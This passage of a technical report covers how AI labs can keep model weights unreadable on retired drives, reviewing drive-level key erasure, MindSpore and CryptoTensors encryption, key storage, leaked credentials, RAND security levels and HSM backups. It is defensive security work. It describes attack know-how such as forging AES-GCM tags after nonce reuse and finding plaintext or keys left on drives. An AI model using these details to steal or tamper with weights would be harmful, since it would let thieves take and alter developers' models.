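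The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, has turned their proposal into a specification. OCP (2025) assumes attackers as capable as a nation-state, and the threats it lists include using invasive techniques to recover a deleted media key. The specification puts a separate block of circuitry in the drive to manage the media keys, so the drive's ordinary firmware has no access to them. All the media keys depend partly on a secret held in fuses, which are bits that a chip can permanently burn. Once the drive destroys that secret, it can report the erasure in a form the operator can check. Google and Microsoft have committed to using the design in their storage products. But version 1.0 was not published until September 2025, so the drives that Google began to erase two months later would have relied on older mechanisms.

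NIST's 2025 revision also added guidance on how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation of sanitization. Pescitelli mentions independent checks that the media keys are gone, but does not explain how they work. If key deletion failed on one of Google's drives, the chunks stored there would still be encrypted, which is a strong argument for two layers with separate keys.

A dead drive may be unable to carry out the command to delete its key. Huffman and Prewitt recommend protecting the media keys with a secret kept outside the drive, so that an operator could destroy the secret even if the drive does not respond. The OCP design allows a similar approach, in which a remote key management service supplies access keys that the drive never stores permanently. If Google cannot erase a disk, its contract still requires it to hold the disk until it is destroyed.

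### What overwriting and shredding cost

Overwriting a modern hard disk takes about an hour per terabyte, according to *Data Sanitization for the Circular Economy* (Hands, Bangert and colleagues, 2022). That is slow for one drive but manageable for a large company. Google reused or resold more than 3 million securely wiped hard drives in 2024, according to *What we’ve learned in 10 years of data center circularity* (Gassmann and Ellis). If the average capacity was 10 TB, an assumed figure, overwriting each drive once would take 30 million drive-hours. To finish in a year, Google would have to overwrite about 3,400 drives at a time, day and night, or three times as many if the average were 30 TB. Verifying the drives would take additional time.

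Drives that cannot be fully overwritten may cost more. Huffman and Prewitt point out that if any part of a drive resists overwriting, the erasure fails and the operator has to destroy the whole drive. Operators that require overwriting therefore destroy some drives that encryption already protects. On solid-state drives, overwriting can still miss data in hidden pages.

Hands and colleagues estimate that owners destroy about 90 percent of hard disks after their first use. They based the estimate on interviews with large cloud companies and disposal firms. Several of the paper's contributors worked for drive makers or companies that process used equipment, so they had an interest in promoting reuse. Google evidently reuses a much larger share of its drives than the industry as a whole, although Pescitelli does not say how many it destroyed.

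They estimate that reusing a hard disk avoids 5.5 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 0.02 kg for recycling its materials. For Google's 3 million drives, that is about 16,500 tonnes for reuse and 60 for recycling. If each drive was worth $50, which is also an assumption, shredding them all would have destroyed $150 million of hardware. These sums are small for Google, but a smaller AI developer would face the same cost per drive.

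Google has continued to keep and sell used parts since it announced the change. *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026) reports that Google harvested more than 7.5 million components from retired data center hardware in 2025 and sold 2.6 million on the secondary market. Those totals include parts other than drives. (ITAD is the trade that disposes of used IT equipment.) Google offers components to its own operations before it sells them, which keeps some drives in its custody longer. Daoud would like Google to report how it tracks components after a sale. For an encrypted drive, the missing information matters only if somebody later discovers a mistake and needs to find the buyer.

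Shredding also protects less than it appears to. Hands and colleagues warn that a 2 mm square of disk platter can hold large amounts of recoverable data, and the storage standard they describe no longer approves shredding for destroying data. If a drive has only ever held properly encrypted chunks, shredding adds little because the data is already unreadable. For a working drive, deleting the device-level key and verifying the deletion is the better choice. Destruction still makes sense for a dead drive whose key nobody can delete, especially if it might contain the weights of a leading model.

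### Storing weights in the same system

Google's design works the same way whatever the chunks contain, so it can encrypt model weights as easily as email. Google says it encrypts all the data it stores, which would include its own models, although the documentation focuses on customers' content. The design is good evidence that a company can encrypt data at very large scale without sending the data itself through a central key service.

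Google's storage system was built to serve data reliably to many programs, and it gives plaintext to any job with the right permissions. One authorized job can therefore read an entire model, however many data keys protect its chunks, and may then write the weights to a disk outside the storage service. Google can require a second engineer to approve sensitive operations, which helps against a single dishonest employee but does not stop approved software from saving a local copy.

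A developer that rents storage from Google also has no control over the default wrapping keys. It cannot make every encrypted copy of a retired model permanently unreadable by having Keystore destroy a wrapping key, because other customers depend on the same key. It can delete the file, and Cloud Storage will delete the file's encryption keys. Google allows up to about six months for deleted data to expire from all its systems, including backups. But to make the data on a drive that has already left the facility unreadable, the developer needs its own wrapping key, which it can create and destroy through Google's Cloud Key Management Service.

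Google counts an object's size as metadata, which it protects less strictly than content. Even without any keys, an attacker might learn a weight file's size and use it to estimate the number of parameters, which some developers keep secret.

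## MindSpore and CryptoTensors: encrypting the weight files

Developers can keep plaintext weights from Google's storage service, or any other, by encrypting them in the program that writes them. MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework for training neural networks, has a built-in option to do this for checkpoints. CryptoTensors is a file format for encrypted weights that existing AI software can load. Researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities published it in December 2025. With both MindSpore and CryptoTensors, the developer has to supply and protect the key.

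### Encrypted checkpoints in MindSpore

A MindSpore training program saves checkpoints through `ModelCheckpoint`, a callback, which is code that the framework runs at set points during training. The developer configures the callback with a `CheckpointConfig` object and passes it to the training function. `CheckpointConfig` sets how often to save and how many files to keep. Its `enc_key` setting takes the encryption key, and `enc_mode` takes the cipher. The example in MindSpore's guide *Model Encryption Protection* saves every 1,875 steps, keeps up to ten files and encrypts them all with the same key.

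To load a checkpoint, the program calls `load_checkpoint` with the same key and cipher. A similar function loads checkpoints split across several files. The program can resume training from the encrypted file without first writing a decrypted copy to disk.

MindSpore encrypts the weights directly with the developer's key instead of using envelope encryption. A retired drive that holds only these files therefore contains no key, not even a wrapped one, and destroying the developer's key makes every copy of the checkpoints unreadable. But replacing the key means re-encrypting all the files. A developer can add envelope encryption by saving each checkpoint with a direct call to `save_checkpoint`. Each time, the program would get a new data key from a key management service, pass it to MindSpore as `enc_key` and save the wrapped version next to the file.

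The guide's examples all write the key into the program, as the 16 characters 0123456789ABCDEF. Nobody should use that key, but even its style is risky. MindSpore treats each character as one byte, and a developer who picks 16 random characters from the same set of 16 has only

16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

possible keys. A system that tests a trillion per second would try them all in about seven months. Sixteen truly random bytes would give 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is far out of reach, and MindSpore also accepts 32-byte keys.

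### Where MindSpore can still write plaintext

MindSpore encrypts checkpoints only if the developer supplies a key. According to its current reference page, `enc_mode` defaults to AES-GCM, so someone who prints the settings of a job with no key will still see "AES-GCM" and may conclude that the checkpoints are encrypted.

Supplying a key does not encrypt everything either. According to its source code, MindSpore 2.6 collects most of the model's parameters in a memory buffer and encrypts the buffer in 64 MiB blocks. However, it writes some data to the file as plaintext, including map parameters, which are lookup tables of learned values, and very large parameters that it handles in slices. Both suit recommendation systems with enormous tables of users and products, and an ordinary language model may contain neither. Loading a file with this plaintext would probably fail, because the file would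 start with plaintext instead of the marker that the decryption code requires. That failure would alert the developer, but only after the plaintext had been written to the drive.

The same version has a setting that sends checkpoints through a separate library, aiturbo. If the developer has supplied an encryption key, MindSpore does not pass it to that library and raises no error. The whole checkpoint then reaches storage in plaintext unless something else encrypts it. By contrast, MindSpore stops with an error if the developer asks it to encrypt a checkpoint in the safetensors format, which it cannot do.

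Developers can also supply their own cipher when they export a finished model. The guide's template is a function that copies the model unchanged, with a comment where the encryption should go. MindSpore does not check that the function encrypts anything. A developer who filled in neither this template nor the matching one for decryption would get a plaintext file that loads without an error.

MindSpore Lite, the version for phones and other small devices, includes a converter that turns an encrypted model into a plaintext one. The operator types the key as part of the command, and command-line shells commonly save past commands in a history file. The drive of a server that runs this converter may therefore hold both the plaintext model and the key.

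A lab can find most of these mistakes by testing the files instead of trusting the settings. The random sampling that works on a whole drive also works on a single checkpoint, where a plaintext table of several gigabytes would be easy to spot.

### Authenticated encryption and repeated nonces

AES-GCM is a form of authenticated encryption, which hides data and detects changes to it. During encryption, GCM computes a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. A program that later reads the data recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. MindSpore's other two modes, AES-CBC and SM4-CBC (which uses a Chinese national standard cipher), produce no tag. MindSpore can add a checksum only to unencrypted checkpoints, and the checksum detects only accidental damage.

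Choosing GCM in MindSpore may not be enough to detect tampering. In a copy of its encryption code from 2021, the GCM mode neither stores an authentication tag when it encrypts nor checks one when it decrypts. The data is still unreadable without the key, but someone who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of a weight, and MindSpore loads the result. Later releases may have fixed this, so a lab should check the version it runs. Tampering matters when a drive returns from repair or outsiders can write to the storage, but not when a drive never comes back.

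Besides letting anyone who knows one file compute another, reusing a nonce under the same key breaks the tags. For a message that fits in a single 16-byte block, the tag is

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S,

where C is the ciphertext, L records the message's length, H is a secret value derived from the key, and S is a mask derived from the key and the nonce. The multiplication follows the rules of a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements, in which ⊕ acts as addition. Two messages of equal length with the same key and nonce have the same L and S, which cancel:

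T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H².

The drive holds all the tags and ciphertexts. To find H, an attacker divides one side of the equation by C₁ ⊕ C₂ and takes the square root, which has only one value in this field. For a 64 MiB message, the equation has a higher degree and could have up to about 4 million solutions, which is still few enough to test. H does not decrypt anything, but an attacker who has it can forge valid tags for any ciphertext, as Packt's *GCM security* explains. A lab might then load an altered checkpoint that passes the check.

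Nonces usually repeat because of ordinary programming mistakes. For example, a program may number its chunks from zero and use each number as the nonce. If 1,000 training processes share a key and all do this, they use the same nonces. A job that crashes and resets its counter also reuses nonces.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a specification for a cipher mode that better tolerates repeated nonces. IETF's *AES-GCM-SIV* describes the effect of a repeated nonce on ordinary GCM as "catastrophic failures" of secrecy, integrity or both. With the alternative mode, a repeated nonce reveals only whether two messages are identical. This mode requires a second pass over the data because the program must process the whole message before it starts encrypting. Neither MindSpore nor CryptoTensors lists it as an option.

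### How many checkpoints one key can cover

A program can avoid counters by choosing each nonce at random, as the 2021 MindSpore code does for each block. The standard GCM nonce is 96 bits long, which allows 7.9 × 10²⁸ values. Repeats become likely long before a program runs through them all, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has even odds of including two with the same birthday. After n random nonces, the chance of at least one repeat is about

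n² ÷ (2 × 2⁹⁶).

NIST's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) requires that the chance of a repeated nonce in GCM be at most 2⁻³². For 2³² messages, or about 4.3 billion, the formula gives a chance of 2⁻³³, or 1 in 8.6 billion, so the usual limit for random nonces is 2³² messages per key.

For a 14 TB checkpoint in chunks of 64 MiB, the count is

14 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 67,108,864 bytes ≈ 209,000 messages,

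and one key can cover

2³² ÷ 209,000 ≈ 20,000 checkpoints.

A training run that saves every hour would take more than two years to reach the limit. A lab that uses the same key for 50 such runs would reach it in about 17 days.

The amount of data encrypted under one key also matters, because with enough ciphertext an attacker gains a small advantage in telling which of two known messages it contains. AWS reports that NIST suggests a limit of 2⁶⁸ bytes, at which this attack has a 50 percent chance of success. AWS keeps the chance below 2⁻³² by default. By the standard estimate, this allows about 6.4 petabytes per key, or 455 of these checkpoints. Exceeding this limit would not let anyone read the weights, so it is a much milder failure than repeating a nonce.

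Using a new data key for each checkpoint stays within both limits. Each key then encrypts 14 TB of data in 209,000 messages, which is 0.005 percent of the nonce limit. A leaked data key also exposes only one checkpoint instead of the whole run.

### The CryptoTensors file

CryptoTensors goes further and uses a separate key for each tensor, which is a block of numbers such as one weight matrix. It builds on Safetensors, a widely used format from Hugging Face that developers adopted because older weight files could run hidden code when opened. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and the numbers follow. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs, which engineers call lazy loading.

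*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the tensors one by one and leaves the header readable, because encrypting the whole file would hide the header and break lazy loading. Each tensor gets a random data key and its own nonce. A wrapping key, called the master key in the paper, encrypts the data keys. GCM ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, and the nonces, tags and wrapped keys go in the header, so an ordinary Safetensors program can still locate every tensor.

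The header has four extra fields. One identifies the wrapping key and the signing key, and can give an address for fetching them. Another contains the nonce, the tag and the wrapped data key for each tensor. The third contains access rules, and the fourth a digital signature that covers the rest of the header. A program opens the file in these steps:

1. It reads the header. If the encryption fields are missing, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
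2. It fetches the key for checking signatures and confirms that nobody has changed the header.
3. It checks the local access rules, which may restrict the file to certain devices.
4. It fetches the wrapping key. If a key management service holds that key, the program sends the service the header and evidence about the machine. The service checks the signature and the remote access rules before it returns the key.
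5. It unwraps a tensor's data key and decrypts the tensor when the program first asks for it. The decrypted copy then stays in memory.

Zhu and colleagues designed the format to protect against an attacker who has the complete file but no keys, as someone who buys a retired drive would. They assume the key management service is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope.

The remote access rules give more protection than the local ones. A thief who has the wrapping key can write a program that ignores the local rules, whereas the key management service applies the remote rules on its own machine. The signature stops a thief from loosening those rules in the header. But the header also gives the location of the key that checks the signature, so a thief could sign a new header and point the service to a matching key unless the service has its own list of trusted signers.

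A more serious weakness is that the service sends out the wrapping key itself, instead of unwrapping one data key at a time. Every server that loads a model therefore receives a key that opens every file wrapped under it. Destroying the service's copy of the key does not complete a cryptographic erase if one of those servers still has a copy. A lab can reduce the damage by using a different wrapping key for each model.

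The readable CryptoTensors header also gives a stranger a fairly complete description of the model, including the number of layers, their dimensions and the exact number of parameters, whereas Google's system may reveal the size of a weight file. For example, Zhu and colleagues used a tensor of shape 151,936 by 1,024 in their tests. Anyone familiar with language models could guess that it assigns 1,024 numbers to each of 151,936 tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads. A developer that keeps its architecture secret would need disk encryption underneath CryptoTensors.

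The format allows a developer to encrypt only some of the tensors. In a test on a model with 399 tensors, encrypting a random 10 percent of them added about 5 percent to the time needed to save the model. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which a small fraction of weights matters far more than the rest, and suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. They measured how much time this saves, but not how well a thief could rebuild the missing tensors. If the model was built from a public one, the thief could fill the gaps with the public version's tensors and train from there. The developer should encrypt every tensor on a drive that will leave the facility.

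Developers can forget to encrypt as easily with CryptoTensors as with MindSpore, because the same function saves both encrypted and ordinary files, and it writes plaintext if they omit the encryption settings. However, the header is readable, so a script can quickly check whether every tensor in every stored file has an encryption entry.

The Python package, CryptoTensors (2026), has been developed further since the paper, and its latest listed release is dated March 2, 2026. According to its documentation, it can now encrypt a tensor in chunks of 2 MiB. It also has functions that rewrap the data keys under a new wrapping key without changing the tensors, which a lab needs to do before it destroys an old wrapping key. On a solid-state drive, the old header may survive in spare blocks after rewrapping, so someone with the old wrapping key could still recover the data keys until the lab destroys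 that wrapping key.

Using a separate data key for each tensor keeps the tensors far below the GCM limits. The wrapping key also has a message limit, and each data key it wraps counts as one message. A file with 707 tensors therefore uses 707 messages, so with random nonces one wrapping key could cover about 6 million such files.

### What the encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on a server with 512 GB of memory and a 10 TB hard disk. They repeated each file benchmark 20 times. They also loaded the models into Transformers and vLLM, two popular programs for running language models. The table compares times in seconds for ordinary Safetensors files and fully encrypted ones.

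| Model | Saving: plain / encrypted | Loading in Transformers: plain / encrypted | Loading in vLLM: plain / encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.1 / 3.4 | 1.2 / 2.7 | 0.3 / 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.2 / 37.7 | 4.6 / 25.6 | 1.7 / 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 / 150.4 | 21.2 / 107.7 | 7.6 / 111.9 |

Encryption slows loading the most. In vLLM, the encrypted models took between 6 and 20 times as long to load. Zhu and colleagues give the average as about 8 times, but the figures in their table average 13. Once loaded, the encrypted models generated text nearly as fast as the unencrypted ones, within 3 percent in vLLM and 6 percent in Transformers. The file for the largest model grew by only 178 KB.

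The cipher causes only a small part of the delay. When Zhu and colleagues saved one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption added 0.21 seconds, with 0.17 spent copying the data in memory and 0.05 encrypting it. Loading the same tensor took 0.41 seconds, including 0.06 for decryption, and most of the rest was copying. Better software could reduce the copying, and the current library already avoids one of the copies on recent versions of Python.

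The comparison also makes the plain files look faster to load than they would be from disk. In a separate loading test, the server read the largest plain model, about 65 GB, in 1.6 seconds, or around 40 GB per second. That is more than a hundred times what one hard disk can deliver, so the file must already have been in memory. Reading it from the disk would take several minutes with or without encryption, and the extra 100 seconds would matter much less.

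The cipher alone ran at about 6.8 GB per second in these tests. At that speed, a single process would encrypt a 14 TB checkpoint in about 34 minutes, and a thousand servers that each encrypted their own share would finish in about two seconds. These estimates extrapolate from one tensor, and Zhu and colleagues tested finished models rather than training checkpoints. Still, the estimates suggest that encryption speed is a poor reason for a large lab to leave its checkpoints in plaintext.

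### Where a training job gets its key

A job that uses either tool must obtain a key, and the simplest examples in both tools' documentation put the key in the program. The table compares five common places to keep it.

| Source of the key | How it can leak | How it can end up on the same drive as the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Repository history, copies of the repository, container images | The job saves a copy of its code with the checkpoint |
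| Configuration file | Backups, shared folders, experiment-tracking services | The job saves its settings with the checkpoint |
| Environment variable | Child programs, error reports, logs | Container software or a job scheduler saves the variable on the server's disk |
| Cluster secret store | Administrators or jobs with overly broad access | The store's database shares a drive with the weights |
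| Key management service with short-lived credentials | A compromised job, or a credential stolen before it expires | The server swaps memory to disk or writes a crash dump |

Anyone who can read the repository can read a key stored in the source code. Deleting the line does not remove the key from the repository's history, and Python may keep a compiled copy of the file that still contains it. The MindSpore guide sensibly tells developers to overwrite the key in memory after use, but this achieves little if the key is also in a script on the server's drive.

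Moving the key to a configuration file keeps it out of the repository if nobody commits the file. But training programs often save the full configuration in the same folder as the checkpoints so that researchers can repeat the experiment. If the configuration includes the key, the program saves the key next to the ciphertext. CryptoTensors can create a similar problem because its header can give the location of a key file on the local machine. If that file is on the same drive as the weights, a thief can use the header to find it.

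Environment variables are named values that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. Every program that the job starts inherits them by default, and error-reporting tools sometimes record them all. Docker, which runs software in containers, saves a container's environment variables in a settings file on the server's disk. If a decryption key is passed this way and the server caches encrypted weights on the same disk, the retired drive will hold both the key and the ciphertext when it leaves the facility.

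A cluster secret store keeps keys in a central database and delivers them to jobs that have permission. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing clusters, can deliver them as files that exist only in the server's memory. By default, however, it stores secrets unencrypted in its database, so the drives holding that database need as much care as drives holding plaintext weights, even if they hold no weights themselves.

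The best of the five is a key management service that authenticates each job with a signed token from the cluster. The token expires within, say, an hour, so nobody has to store a permanent password, and a token left on a retired drive is useless by the time anyone finds it. The service can also keep its wrapping keys in an HSM or release keys only to enclaves.

The job still has the data key in memory while using it. With MindSpore's callback, the key stays there for the whole run, because the program needs it at every save. Lab administrators should therefore turn off swapping and crash dumps on training servers, or encrypt the disks they write to. They should also check that the job does not reach the key service with a permanent credential from a configuration file, since anyone who finds the file can use it to request the key.

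### Secrets leaked by AI companies

In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of 50 leading private AI companies. Its researchers, Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, found that 65 percent had leaked working credentials on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025). The leaks included API keys and access tokens, which act as passwords for software services.

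Wiz searched places that ordinary scans miss, including the full history of each repository and its forks (copies under other accounts), and forks that their owners had deleted, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reported that one company with 14 members and no public repositories had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none.

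Some of the secrets gave access to models. Expert Insights' *Top AI Companies Are Leaking API Secrets On GitHub, Says Wiz* (2025) lists Hugging Face, where companies store weights, and Weights & Biases, which records training runs, among the services involved. According to FOMO Daily, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. A thief with that token could have downloaded the models without physical access to a drive.

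The coverage includes no examples of leaked keys for encrypted weights, so the study cannot show how often those leak. The study also covers only what was visible on GitHub, and its list of private companies excludes Google and Meta. But a key written into a training script would go through the same repositories, and the study is good evidence that even well-funded AI companies fail to keep secrets out of them.

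A leaked encryption key is also harder to deal with than a leaked token, which a company can cancel within minutes of discovering the leak. Once the company has sold a drive, it can't stop a leaked data key from decrypting the weights on it.

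## NSA, CISA and RAND guidance: keys in hardware security modules

A developer who takes the key out of the training script has to protect it on another machine. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) recommends a hardware security module for this. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, wrote the guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

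An HSM protects a wrapping key well, but it cannot protect a data key after sending it to a server. Most operators also keep a backup of the HSM in case it breaks. A thief with a retired drive would do better to attack the servers or the backup than the HSM.

### The joint guidance

The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that run other developers' models on their own premises or in a private cloud. They advise encrypting weights, outputs and logs at rest and keeping the keys in an HSM. They also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of each model release, with the keys in a vault or HSM, so that nobody can get the keys and the encrypted model "at the same location." Selling a server that holds the encrypted model and has the key on its boot drive would break that rule.

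Access to the weights should require two people. If the organization applies the same rule to the keys, a single dishonest employee cannot unwrap a data key for an accomplice who has bought one of its old drives.

NSA and its partners want organizations to remove models and keys irretrievably, "without any retention or remnants," when a process that exposed them ends. That is very hard to do with plaintext on a solid-state drive. Depending on the system's needs, the agencies also recommend backups that nobody can change, which means nobody can delete a model from them. They do not explain how to reconcile the two recommendations. Cryptographic erase comes closest, because destroying the key leaves the ciphertext in the backup but makes it unreadable.

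The guidance also lists an HSM as one place to store the weights themselves. Ordinary HSMs have room for keys but not for terabytes of weights, so in practice an operator would encrypt the weights on normal storage. The guidance has no section on retiring hardware.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, is more detailed. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and describes five security levels. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below it and includes the measures from all lower levels.

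| Level | Attacker | Main requirements for stored weights and keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system that requires authentication |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Weights and keys on dedicated machines, not shared with less secure programs or other organizations |
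| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A key generated inside an enclave and stored only there |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key; weights on an isolated network or in HSM-like devices |

RAND gives Google's Keystore as an example of a suitable key management system for level 2. But a developer that rents ordinary cloud storage would not meet level 3, because it shares the machines with other customers.

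At level 4, the data key never leaves the enclave, which runs only signed code that auditors have checked. At lower levels, a key management service can send the key to an ordinary server, whose administrators may be able to read it from memory. RAND included this although the technology was immature, and noted that enclaves on graphics processors did not yet protect against physical attacks. RAND does not explain how the key would survive a restart, which matters for a cluster with thousands of enclaves.

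For level 5, RAND proposes a new kind of device that would hold the complete weights and run the model but have no means of outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing example. It also wants the casing to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, but that standard has only four levels.

Level 5 also requires data on storage leaving an isolated network to be encrypted, and the media must be easy to destroy and able to hold at most a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50 GB may leave in a month by all routes combined. For a 2 TB model, the largest permitted device would hold 20 GB, so a retired 20 TB drive would be a thousand times too big. RAND makes an exception for its proposed HSM-like devices, but not for ordinary encrypted drives. It therefore does not treat encryption as enough to release a drive when the threat is the strongest attackers.

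The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable.

None of the levels has its own measure for disposing of drives, although level 2 includes shredding printed documents. Level 3 includes one indirectly, through NIST's security requirements for government contractors, who must sanitize or destroy media before disposal or reuse.

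### Work on level 5 since 2024

A nonprofit task force with members from AI labs, governments and data center companies has begun to turn level 5 into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

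One of these is a separate key store on each AI accelerator, the chip that does the model's calculations. The server around the chip could not access that store. The accelerator would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt anything it sends back. The server would therefore have no plaintext to write to drives that are later retired. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current hardware falls short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

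The draft also extends two-person approval to cryptographic keys. It suggests enforcing this by splitting a key so that no one person ever has all of it.

Unlike RAND's version of level 5, the draft provides for moving large amounts of encrypted data out of a facility on physical media. It divides a lab's network into isolated zones, each in a single building, and limits how fast data can leave them. These zones are called "Weight Enclaves," but they are parts of a network, not hardware enclaves. A lab that needs to move more than the limit allows must carry the data on encrypted media with "appropriate physical safeguards." The drives would therefore stay in the lab's custody even though they are encrypted.

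The draft does not cover media disposal. It adds requirements to NIST's main catalog of security controls but includes nothing from the catalog's section on protecting and sanitizing media. The finished standard will build on existing government rules for secret data, so it may take its disposal requirements from those. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national program to reach level 5.

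### Why an HSM handles only keys

HSM speeds vary, but suppose one can encrypt 100 MB per second and unwrap 1,000 data keys per second. Decrypting a 14 TB checkpoint inside it would take

14,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours.

The HSM unwraps the checkpoint's 32-byte data key in a thousandth of a second. The servers then decrypt the weights on their own processors, which is far faster than using the HSM, but each server must have the data key. The HSM therefore protects the wrapping key, which almost no other machine ever holds, while the data key may be in the memory of thousands of servers.

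### Restarting 10,000 servers

Suppose a power failure stops a training run on 10,000 servers. The last checkpoint is 14 TB, so each server has to load a 1.4 GB share. The restart goes roughly like this:

1. Staff bring the HSMs back online. Some models need several people with smart cards to unlock them. The key management service must be able to start without reading any disk whose key it holds, or neither could start.
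2. Each server obtains a short-lived credential, and the HSM unwraps the checkpoint's data key for it.
3. The server decrypts its share. At the 6.8 GB per second that Zhu and colleagues measured for the cipher, this takes 0.2 seconds.

One HSM could answer all 10,000 requests in 10 seconds. But if servers retry after five seconds without a response, half of them will send a second request and make the queue longer. Programmers usually avoid this by making each server wait a random time before it retries.

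If a single data key encrypts the whole checkpoint, 10,000 servers hold copies of that key, and a thief can decrypt the checkpoint with any one copy. The lab could instead encrypt each server's share with its own key. The HSM would still handle 10,000 requests, but a key stolen from one server's memory would decrypt only 1.4 GB, or 0.01 percent of the checkpoint.

That advantage shrinks if some servers do not come back. If 100 of them fail, the other 9,900 have to divide the work again, and many will need shares that another server saved. The service must therefore let any server in the job unwrap any of the job's keys, which also lets an attacker who controls one server request all 10,000. But a server would normally request only a few keys, so a simple alert could catch one that requests thousands.

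Using a separate key for each tensor can overload the HSM. If a model file has 707 tensors and 10,000 servers each load the whole model to answer users' questions, they would make 7.07 million key requests. At 1,000 requests per second, the HSM would take almost two hours to process them. If each server has eight graphics processors that rent for $2 an hour each, the delay wastes about $300,000. The lab can avoid this by wrapping the 707 keys under one key for the model and having the HSM unwrap only that key. This exposes nothing extra on a server, because each server needs the entire model anyway.

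With only one HSM, a failure would also leave all 10,000 servers idle, so operators run several with the same wrapping key. Cryptographic erase then requires destroying the key in every HSM.

### What a thief could do with each kind of key

Suppose a thief has bought enough retired drives to assemble 100 encrypted checkpoints, each with its own wrapped data key. The table compares what the thief would gain from each of four further thefts.

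| Stolen item | What the thief can read | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One data key | The checkpoint encrypted with it | Nothing about drives that have left |
| A working credential for the key management service | Every checkpoint whose key the credential may unwrap | Cancel the credential, which does not take back keys already unwrapped |
| An HSM backup without the cards that unlock it | Nothing | Destroy the old wrapping keys and secure the cards |
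| An HSM backup and enough cards | Everything protected by the wrapping keys in it | Nothing about drives that have left |

A data key is the easiest of these to find because so many servers have it, but it does the least damage.

A thief with a credential also needs a network connection to the service, which logs each request. But unwrapping 100 keys takes a tenth of a second at the speed assumed above, so cancelling the credential an hour later would be too late. The lab has to limit in advance what each credential can do. For instance, a training job needs its latest checkpoints but rarely last year's, so the service could require a second person's approval to unwrap older keys. Retired drives tend to hold older data, so this would protect most of what is on them.

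The unlocked backup is the worst loss because the thief can load it into another HSM of the same type and unwrap keys offline, with no permission checks, log or time limit. The stolen copies still work even if the lab later deletes the wrapping keys from its own HSMs.

### Backups and the risk of losing the weights

Without a backup of the key, a fire or a faulty HSM could make the weights permanently unreadable. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models may cost far more. A lab has to weigh that loss against the chance that somebody steals the backup.

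Many HSMs encrypt their backups with a secret that they split among several smart cards. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of five cards can recover it. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the secret s in a curve,

f(x) = s + ax + bx²,

where a and b are random numbers. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite field.) The five cards hold f(1) to f(5). Three points determine the curve and therefore f(0), which is s. With only two points, every value of s remains equally likely, so two stolen cards reveal nothing.

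Requiring more cards makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each card has a 5 percent chance of being lost and a separate 5 percent chance of being copied by a thief who already has the backup.

| Cards needed | Chance that the lab cannot use its backup | Chance that the thief can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 33,000 |

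These figures assume that the cards are independent. If three of them are in the same safe, one fire or one burglary is enough.

At level 5, RAND rules out key recovery, so if someone loses the password or security key, the data cannot be recovered. This leaves no backup key for attackers to steal and makes it much easier to show that a deleted key no longer exists. But it fits poorly with the joint guidance's advice to archive an encrypted copy of every release, since an archive cannot be read without its key.

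A lab can reduce the risk of loss without exporting any wrapping key by putting HSMs at three sites, letting each generate its own wrapping key, and storing three versions of every data key, one wrapped by each HSM. Any one site could then unwrap the data key. If each HSM had an independent 1 percent chance of losing its wrapping key, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. On a strict reading, RAND's rule would prohibit this, because the other two sites provide alternative access. The lab would also have three HSMs to defend instead of one. But there would be no portable backup to steal, so for most labs this is a better choice than a card-protected backup.

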